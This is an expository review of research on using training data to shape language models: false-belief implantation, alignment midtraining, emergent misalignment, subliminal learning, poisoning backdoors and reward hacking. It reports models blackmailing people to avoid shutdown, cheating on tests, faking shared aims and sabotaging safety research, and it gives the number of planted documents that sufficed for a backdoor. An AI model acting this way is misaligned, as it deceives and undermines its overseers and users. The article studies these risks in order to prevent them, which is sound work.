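The contradiction is smaller than it sounds because the two groups set different tasks. Wang and colleagues needed a model to repeat particular falsehoods about four topics. EleutherAI needed its models to do worse on an exam covering a whole field, and teaching a model a false answer to one question doesn't change its answers to the others. At 2,000 to 10,000 documents per fact, corrupting a thousand facts would take 1 to 5 billion tokens, up to a tenth of EleutherAI's midtraining data.

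The filtered models' scores with the answer options hidden were also near chance already, so false documents could hardly lower them, but anything accurate in the documents could raise them. A false account of a virus still uses the field's real vocabulary and probably includes many correct background details. Knowing this vocabulary may help a model rule out answer options, even if it has learned nothing that would help an attacker. If this is what happened, the scores should rise less when the options are hidden. In any case, a developer who adds false documents to a filtered corpus should check that they do not restore some of what the filter removed.

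### Honesty and trust

One objection to implanting falsehoods is that a developer who wants an honest model should not lie to it. The falsehoods can also harm users, who will burn their cakes if they follow a model's sincere advice to bake at 450°F. The training might also make the model less accurate about other facts, or less trusting of its developers.

There is some evidence of wider damage. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a LessWrong post, reports a probe's scores for unrelated statements, some true (the Great Wall is in China) and some false (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). In a model with 8 billion parameters, the gap between the average scores for true and false statements was 0.88 before training, 0.78 after training on the cake fact, and 0.67 after training on the claim that arithmetic depends on location. Most of the change came from lower scores for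 true statements. The probe could still easily separate true statements from false ones, and a change in its scores doesn't necessarily change the model's answers.

Wang and colleagues found little change in how Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama scored on standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness. College chemistry scores did not fall even after training on false information about dangerous chemicals. This kind of training is meant to back up a model's refusals, but it can weaken them. When models were taught false information about dangerous topics, their score for refusing harmful requests fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90. An automated attack that had failed against the original model also worked on them, although their answers still contained the false information.

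The effect on trust is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues worry that models may come to expect their beliefs to be altered by people, and may then doubt true statements. This would matter if a developer needed a model to believe a promise or a warning. They also note that current models often express discomfort about learning false information, though whether models have preferences that deserve moral weight is an open question. They advise caution outside research. They think a developer who uses the method in a widely deployed model should tell both the public and the model, even without saying which facts are false.

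Telling models that they had learned something false weakened most of the beliefs only slightly, so disclosure seems compatible with the method. But a model that knows only that some of its training was false has reason to doubt all of it. Naming the subject, such as virology, would limit that doubt, but it would also tell an attacker which answers to distrust.

Implanting false beliefs only in research models avoids misleading the public, but it may not fully protect models' trust in their developers. Researchers want test models to resemble deployed ones as closely as possible, and later models will probably be trained on text about these experiments. A deployed model could then reasonably suspect that it is a test model and that its developers have lied to it. These concerns don't apply to implanting true facts, for which synthetic documents are just another source of training text.

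## Teaching values and motives before fine-tuning

Synthetic documents can also teach a model about AI systems. A base model's training data already includes a lot of text about them, from science fiction to research papers about machines that deceive their makers. When a developer later has the model write the answers of "an AI assistant", it draws on that text to predict how such an assistant behaves. Post-training examples cover only some of the situations the model will encounter, and in the others it may fall back on those predictions.

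Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and misaligned if it doesn't, for example if it deceives them or resists being switched off. One hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, is that stories about misaligned AI in the training data help make models misaligned. If so, developers could also help make models aligned by adding text about AI systems that behave well.

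### Labelling good and bad text

Early attempts to shape a model's conduct during pretraining used labels instead of stories. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wanted small models to produce less offensive text, fewer personal details and tidier Python code. Of the five methods they compared, conditional training worked best. An automatic scorer R rates each sentence or line x of the training data, and the training program puts a marker in front of it:

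marker(x) = "good" if R(x) ≥ t, and "bad" otherwise

When the developer uses the model, the program places the good marker before the model's output and prevents the model from writing the bad marker. This reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten.

Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned conventionally pretrained models on labelled text, for either 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens. These models remained much more toxic than the one trained with labels throughout pretraining. The result suggested that behaviour is easier to teach early, but the labels marked only the quality of a passage and did not explain how an AI assistant should act or why.

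### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI changes how a model acts when it plays an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. One had ordinary web data. For another, they used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. The other two had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. These documents, written in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots, explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

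The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it pursue the developers' goals or secretly pursue the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, describing similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

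| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is better evidence than the first, because thousands of documents describing the right choice in a given situation come close to teaching the answer. Even in the second column, the documents about aligned AI cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the models were not tested on very unfamiliar questions.

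The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would give the misaligned answer half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent may partly reflect the lack of a clear preference. The documents about misaligned AI also had no effect on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI helped on both sets of questions, but adding good examples helped far more.

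Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of answers from which the models learned to prefer the better one. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The gap might be smaller in a commercial model, because the safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests rather than the deception and power-seeking that the test measured.

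The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct conduct that the model has learned to recognise, much as Li and colleagues found with toxic posts from 4chan. If that is right, developers have little reason to find and remove every story about treacherous AI from the training data.

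Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the researchers added documents about aligned AI throughout training. They call the average drop minor, but scores fell by 11 points on both an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. They trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

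A fine-tuning example shows what an assistant did, but often fits more than one motive. An assistant that always recommends the cheaper of two equivalent medicines could be protecting the patient's budget or the insurer's profits, and a model that inferred the wrong motive would behave wrongly when the two conflicted. Model Spec Midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to teach the model the intended motive before fine-tuning. The developer midtrains the model on documents about its model spec, a written statement of how the model should behave, then fine-tunes it on examples. Baines and colleagues credit this work with first showing that midtraining can improve how a model generalises to behaviour that the fine-tuning did not cover.

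Anthropic tried a similar approach after Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test. In the fictional scenario, the models found out that they were about to be shut down and that the person responsible, whom they blackmailed, was having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the models' safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. Given a dramatic plot and the means to act, the models seem to have continued it the way fiction about AI usually goes. In a related test where the AI could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name. This fits the explanation, because safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves rather than how AI systems in general do.

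The researchers therefore trained base models on synthetic documents before fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations. Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AI systems living up to the constitution. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar traps.

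Many of the stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

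They have better evidence that giving reasons matters, though it comes from fine-tuning. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passed up an opportunity to misbehave. This reduced its misconduct rate in similar tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data to about 1 per cent. A set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice worked equally well with 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth as many, and led to better behaviour in a broader audit. Claude had rewritten the advice to match the constitution more closely, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

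Models learned the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content, especially on tests of factual recall. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. The learning was still incomplete, since even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about its own.

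To test whether the effect would last, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small Claude model. The versions trained on constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents had taught. Anthropic does not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

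### A charter against profit

In September 2026, Baines and colleagues tested midtraining under less favourable conditions. They invented a world in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages, with two possible motives, following a charter or making a profit. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it has enough skill, has any specialty the voyage requires, and has completed fewer than three runs that week. The qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year has priority, with further rules for ties. None of the charter's rules involve cost, but a dispatcher who wants profit hires the cheapest crew, so the researchers could make the two motives agree or conflict by changing the prices.

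They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After basic instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew, so the examples did not show which motive lay behind the choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A version midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Under these conditions, midtraining influenced which motive the model followed, as its supporters hope it will.

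The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with assignments in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time after this change. In the reverse experiment, a few charter-following examples reduced the profit model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent. More midtraining, up to a billion tokens, did not remove this sensitivity.

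The reversal is less strange than it looks. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so the 164 contained all the evidence about which one was right. Suppose that a dispatcher who follows the charter would hire the cheaper crew by mistake in one such case out of ten, and a dispatcher who wants profit would hire it in nine out of ten. By Bayes' rule, after n examples,

odds in favour of profit = initial odds × 9ⁿ

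Ten examples would outweigh initial odds of a billion to one in favour of the charter. Models don't follow this rule exactly, and the midtrained preferences did not disappear completely, but the rule suggests why adding documents does little to protect against consistent counterexamples. Developers would still want a model to treat a few contrary examples as mistakes, because real fine-tuning data always contains some mistakes.

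Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change. The two versions of the charter model knew the rules equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit. Kutasov and colleagues had found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, and took this as a sign that the models had absorbed it. The two results are compatible because recall can measure how well a model has learned the documents without measuring whether later training has taught it to act differently.

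Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. This time, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, but only five of its seven clauses affected the answers. The models learned those five perfectly, even without the charter documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses in general terms instead of showing dispatchers applying them. This is a problem for the more ambitious uses of midtraining, since developers cannot write demonstrations for situations they have not thought of.

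A second invented setting gave a worse result. The researchers midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used only four of the language's eight unusual rules. During fine-tuning, the models began to follow the other four less often. They may have learned from the examples that programmers do not use those features.

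Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the charter documents even without conflicting examples. In a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After this reinforcement learning, the models chose profit slightly more than half the time, whichever documents they had seen. When both motives earn the same reward, a model may adopt the one that is easier to apply, and finding the lowest price is much easier than working through the charter.

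When Gemma could reason in writing before answering, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents. It still chose the cheaper crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

These experiments mostly used one training run per condition and a deliberately simple task. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may also be worse than large companies' private methods. But a method that prevents misconduct in unforeseen situations should withstand a few bad examples.

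### Preparing a model for bad examples

A developer who expects bad examples in the fine-tuning data could use midtraining to limit what the model learns from them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) revived the idea of a marker for this purpose, adding a new token to a model's vocabulary and midtraining the model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. According to the documents, AI systems may behave badly for research purposes when the marker is present, but behave well otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the marker in the system prompt, and tested it without the marker.

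In a model with 120 billion parameters, this midtraining reduced dangerous advice from 49 to 21 per cent of answers and other kinds of misconduct from 41 to 17 per cent. The comparison model had the same fine-tuning and prompts but no special midtraining. The treated model was still learning from the fine-tuning examples, since it adopted their harmless features, such as answering in German.

However, the method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning could also bring back the misconduct, even without the marker. Explicitly telling the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning led to less dangerous advice in later tests and needed no midtraining. The experiment therefore supports the idea that midtraining can influence later learning more than it supports using this method.

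### Reasoning training and unrelated fine-tuning

Later training can weaken the documents' effect even when it doesn't contradict them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and factual questions, without any safety training.

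On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study and all three scored much better. In tests of open conversation, both sets of documents usually led to better behaviour than no documents, with little consistent difference between the two sets. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the documents about misaligned AI helped more. In tests that required the model to act, such as programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating, the three models behaved about equally well on average.

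OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject of misalignment more prominent, so that the models learned good conduct more quickly from reinforcement learning. The documents may also have helped the models recognise the tests as tests, which would make even the positive results less reassuring. The researchers did not check for this.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a small study of animal welfare, also found that the effect faded. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose the subject partly because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of added documents easier to see. Their documents described competent institutions that took animal welfare into account and got better results, and linked this attitude to being a helpful and honest AI assistant, but never told the model to care about animals. An 8-billion-parameter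 Llama model scored 77 per cent on 26 questions about animal welfare after training on 3,000 documents, compared with 40 per cent after training on questions and answers with similar content. The model trained on documents also became more compassionate towards people.

The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The form of the text may not fully explain the initial advantage, because the model trained on documents learned from about 5 million tokens and the other model from only about 190,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have favoured arguments in its own style.

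### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in what the developers wanted to teach, in the training that followed and in how closely the tests resembled the documents.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Test | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems making good choices | Conversations, with safety examples on other subjects | Questions about similar choices | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without the documents |
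| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | Conversations, then rewards for harmless behaviour | Blackmail and similar scenarios | Lasting improvement |
| Baines and colleagues | Dispatchers who follow a charter | Assignments, 2% of them favouring profit | Charter against profit | 13% charter choices, against 90% without the contrary examples |
| OpenAI | Tice and colleagues' documents | Reasoning, without safety training | Tasks with opportunities to cheat or scheme | None on average |
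| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Institutions that consider animal welfare | 5,000 unrelated examples | Questions about animal welfare | None |

Differences in later training probably explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic's later training rewarded the conduct that its documents described, and the documents' effect lasted. OpenAI's later training was unrelated to the conduct in its documents, and the effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents. When Baines and colleagues included examples that contradicted the documents, the model mostly followed the examples. Midtraining seems to work best as a supplement to good post-training, which is how Anthropic uses it.

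The content of the documents may also matter. Tice and colleagues described many AI systems in particular situations, whereas Anthropic described the character of one named assistant and the reasons behind its conduct. The assistant's later conversations could reinforce that whole character. Nobody outside Anthropic has tested this explanation with Anthropic's documents.

The negative results are also mixed. On blackmail, the only kind of test that OpenAI and Anthropic share, OpenAI's model behaved better after training on documents about aligned AI than after training on documents about misaligned AI. The average over OpenAI's tests of action also hides some gains and losses. A fair comparison would train models on each company's documents and then give them the same post-training, once with rewards that favour good conduct and once with rewards that can be earned by cheating.

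Developers may also be able to teach some values without documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to teach a model beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in subjects the training did not cover, and say the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If other groups can reproduce these results, midtraining would have to improve on them to justify the extra effort.

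### When to begin

Tice and colleagues compared adding documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining with adding them only in the last 1 per cent of training. Adding them late was almost as effective. After post-training, those models chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for models that had seen the documents throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. It also lost less general ability on average, although its score on the MMLU exam fell from 53 to 47 per cent. The small difference in behaviour is probably worth accepting for a developer, because testing new documents late in training does not require another full pretraining run.

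Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied timing with a different aim, to make models refuse harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, at first using only text rated safe. After 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, they added examples of refusals and harmful text rewritten to explain the danger. In one version, they also scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

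With ordinary text generation, the models that started receiving the new material after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals, starting at 20 per cent worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language and the world before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety.

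The best time to introduce the warning marker changed when they used it to guide the output. Their program keeps ten continuations of an answer and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. This generally worked best in the model trained with the marker from the start, presumably because it had the most training in associating the marker with harmful text. But when an automated attack searched for strings of characters that would make the models comply, the models introduced to the marker later did better with this method too.

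Starting earlier also meant training for longer on the new material, so the experiment does not completely separate timing from quantity. If only quantity mattered, though, starting at once should have given the best result in every comparison, and it did not. Tice and colleagues' results don't contradict these findings, because teaching a model what to expect of an AI is a different task from teaching it to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Neither study supports a general rule that values should be taught first.

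### Raising a model instead of correcting it

The strongest case for teaching values from the start of training is a proposal that nobody has yet tested in full. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods give a model its abilities first and then add values as a thin layer that users can easily get around. They would rewrite the entire pretraining corpus so that the model learns values together with everything else. They compare this to nuclear engineering, where designers learned from accidents to build reactors that are safe by design instead of adding safety devices to dangerous ones.

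The rewritten corpus would describe the experiences of a single "I". Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would learn from an account of someone reading it. A lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The material would progress from simple to difficult, for example from definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption, and then to the ethical dilemmas of journalists and doctors. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate many authors, and a clever prompt can bring out any of them. Aydin and colleagues hope that a constant narrator would give the model one character to return to, and tie its knowledge and skills so closely to its values that it would be hard to use one without the other.

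Some evidence supports Aydin and colleagues' proposal. Korbak and colleagues got better results from using labels throughout pretraining than from adding them later, and Anthropic's most successful documents included stories that narrated a character's thoughts. Baines and colleagues' dispatch experiments don't refute the proposal, because their models had already learned from trillions of tokens without the charter before they were given a few hundred million tokens about it. Sam and colleagues' results raise doubts about teaching values from the first token, though Aydin and colleagues also want to begin with simple material.

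Rewriting a training corpus would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Slocum and colleagues paid $16 to $80 for about 20 million tokens of synthetic documents. At those prices, a corpus of 7.1 trillion tokens, the size of Instella-MoE's, would cost roughly $6 million to $28 million to rewrite. Aydin and colleagues suggest using existing models for this. They argue that it doesn't matter if these models are easy to manipulate, since nobody would be trying to manipulate them during the rewriting.

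That answers the worry about attacks but not about ordinary mistakes. If the model that rewrites the corpus has a subtle bias, it could spread that bias through every subject, and if the method worked, the bias would be hard to correct. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to commit to a set of values at the start, and that the finished model might not adapt easily to other purposes. They see this as partly an advantage, because a model that anyone can redirect is also easy to misuse. Their argument is persuasive for values that almost everyone shares, such as honesty, but much less so for contested ones, which a developer may later have good reason to change.

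Researchers could test the claim that values and abilities would become inseparable on a small scale. They could pretrain one small model on ordinary text and another on the same text rewritten in this way, with the charter's principles throughout, and then fine-tune both on assignments that favour profit. If the proposal is right, the second model should need far more than 164 examples to abandon the charter, or become a worse dispatcher when it does.

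## When fine-tuning data teaches more than was intended

In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 164 contrary examples changed the motive they illustrated. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that appears in none of the examples. A model taught one narrow habit may act differently in conversations about other subjects, and developers can't always predict this by reading the training data.

### Insecure code and malicious advice

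In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code and their answers. Every answer contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. When the researchers asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model behave worse in many other ways, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

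Two control datasets helped locate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second control contained the same insecure code, Betley and colleagues suggested that the misalignment depends on whether the answer implies bad intentions. Someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's program probably means harm, unlike someone who gives a teacher an example of one.

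Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found a limit to the second control in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a stated benign purpose gave almost no misaligned answers. But when they added phrases about class materials and legitimate purposes to the questions, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same phrases, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent. In GPT-4.1, at least, stating a benign purpose had limited the misalignment to certain conversations but had not removed it.

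Training on wrong answers in subjects other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight such subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. All eight caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to spot and filter out. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a representation of bad conduct that the model already has.

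To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Strengthening one feature, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Reasoning models trained on bad answers also sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

Owain Evans, who worked on several of these studies, explained the idea to Qureshi (2026). Pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of people. Someone who sabotages programs but is kind and honest in everything else would be very unusual, so the sabotage is more likely to come from a generally malicious character. Evans does not think this is a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

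### Examples that look harmless

If a model learns what kind of character would give the answers it is trained on, even harmless answers could cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused some emergent misalignment, but training on popular tastes did not.

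A more elaborate experiment used 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless biographical answers that matched Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. The biographical questions each asked for the answer in a distinctive format. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and asked the model its name in that format, it called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Evans told Qureshi that such a model also gave Hitler's views on politics, a subject the researchers had kept out of the data. The method also worked with early American presidents, who appear much less often in pretraining data.

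A filter that judges examples one at a time would have no reason to reject any of the 90 answers. A reviewer would have to consider what the answers imply together, and could easily fail to recognise a more obscure person whom the model knows from pretraining. A filter could recognise the flaws in the insecure code, but it would also need to check the request, because the same code affected the model differently depending on why the user wanted it.

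### Traits that pass through numbers

Reading the whole dataset may not help either. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write number sequences, and filtered out anything that referred to owls. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers then preferred owls too. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites studies in which misalignment passed between models in the same way.

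The usual explanation depends on the two models having started from the same parameters, θ₀. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the teacher's parameters as θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change that created the preference and ε is its size. If training on the numbers moves the student from θ₀ by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

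The student therefore gets closer to the teacher if δ points even slightly in the direction of Δ and the step is small enough. Cloud and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student in this way. The topic of the outputs doesn't matter, because the same parameters produce both the numbers and the preference. In a student with a different starting point, the changes that reproduce the numbers may be unrelated to the preference for owls, and they found no transfer between such models.

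In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition in thousands of runs with small base models. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control to name the chosen animal, and the size of the gain among those students. All the models are from the Pythia family, except in the last row, which pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

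| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require the teacher and student to share starting parameters. Sharing them made transfer much stronger in Pythia but not in OLMo, where students that shared only the pretraining corpus with their teacher had a median gain of 3.4 points, compared with 2.1 for those that shared only the starting parameters. In both families, transfer was strongest when teacher and student were the same model.

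In these small models, the teacher passed on much of its preference through how often it used particular numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier studies of chat models found that similar changes to the data nearly eliminated the effect, so the signal may be subtler in larger models.

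No filter based on visible content can prevent this, because the data contains nothing objectionable to find. The developer needs to know which model wrote the data and how that model behaves. This matters for much of the training described so far, since developers often use one model to write another's training data. Anthropic, for instance, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical advice that Claude had rewritten. Using a model from an unrelated family to write the data should reduce the risk, though Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered prose.

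### Two hundred and fifty planted documents

Outsiders can also put text into a training corpus, because most of the corpus comes from public web pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first fine-tuning the models for a task.

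With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, but 100 documents were too few for any of them. The number needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, but for the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The absolute number also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding clean text probably does little because it almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the planted documents teach.

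An ordinary quality filter might remove planted gibberish, which is visible, but it would have to miss very few documents. At 98 per cent recall, the rate EleutherAI measured for its keyword list, a filter would miss 250 of every 12,500 documents it should remove. Missing that many would hardly matter if the aim were to keep a model ignorant of virology, but 250 planted documents could be enough for a backdoor. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages, and how quickly it did so depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted text.

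### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Reinforcement learning can supply bad examples that nobody wrote or planted, because a model may learn to cheat for a high score (reward hacking). For instance, it may end a program before the tests can run. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn such tricks on programming tasks. The model also began to reason about harmful goals and to pretend to share its developers' aims. According to Evans, it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers had it help with that work in a real codebase.

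In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described possible tricks in the prompt. They then tested whether the model would, for example, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague to gain influence. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

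Wang and colleagues got a milder result from a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. They also used a fairly strict definition of misalignment, which required either an intent to harm or control people or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

Filtering documents cannot remove examples of cheating that the model itself writes during training. The developer can repair the tests or monitor the model's answers, but will probably miss some of the cheating, so it is useful to limit what the model learns from it.

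### Adding good examples

An obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model further on good data. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour on their tests, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment.

Dubiński and colleagues suspected that such tests were too easy. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions again. Even when nine tenths of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they told the models to write their answers as a Python string, which made the conversation look more like the training data, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 43.3 per cent for GPT-4.1. When only a fifth of the data was insecure code, the rates were still 22.3 and 31.2 per cent.

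Another experiment suggests why. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained a poisonous ingredient, and every poisonous recipe was for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Adding normal meat recipes had shown the model that the poisoning occurred only in fish recipes, not that poisoning people was wrong.

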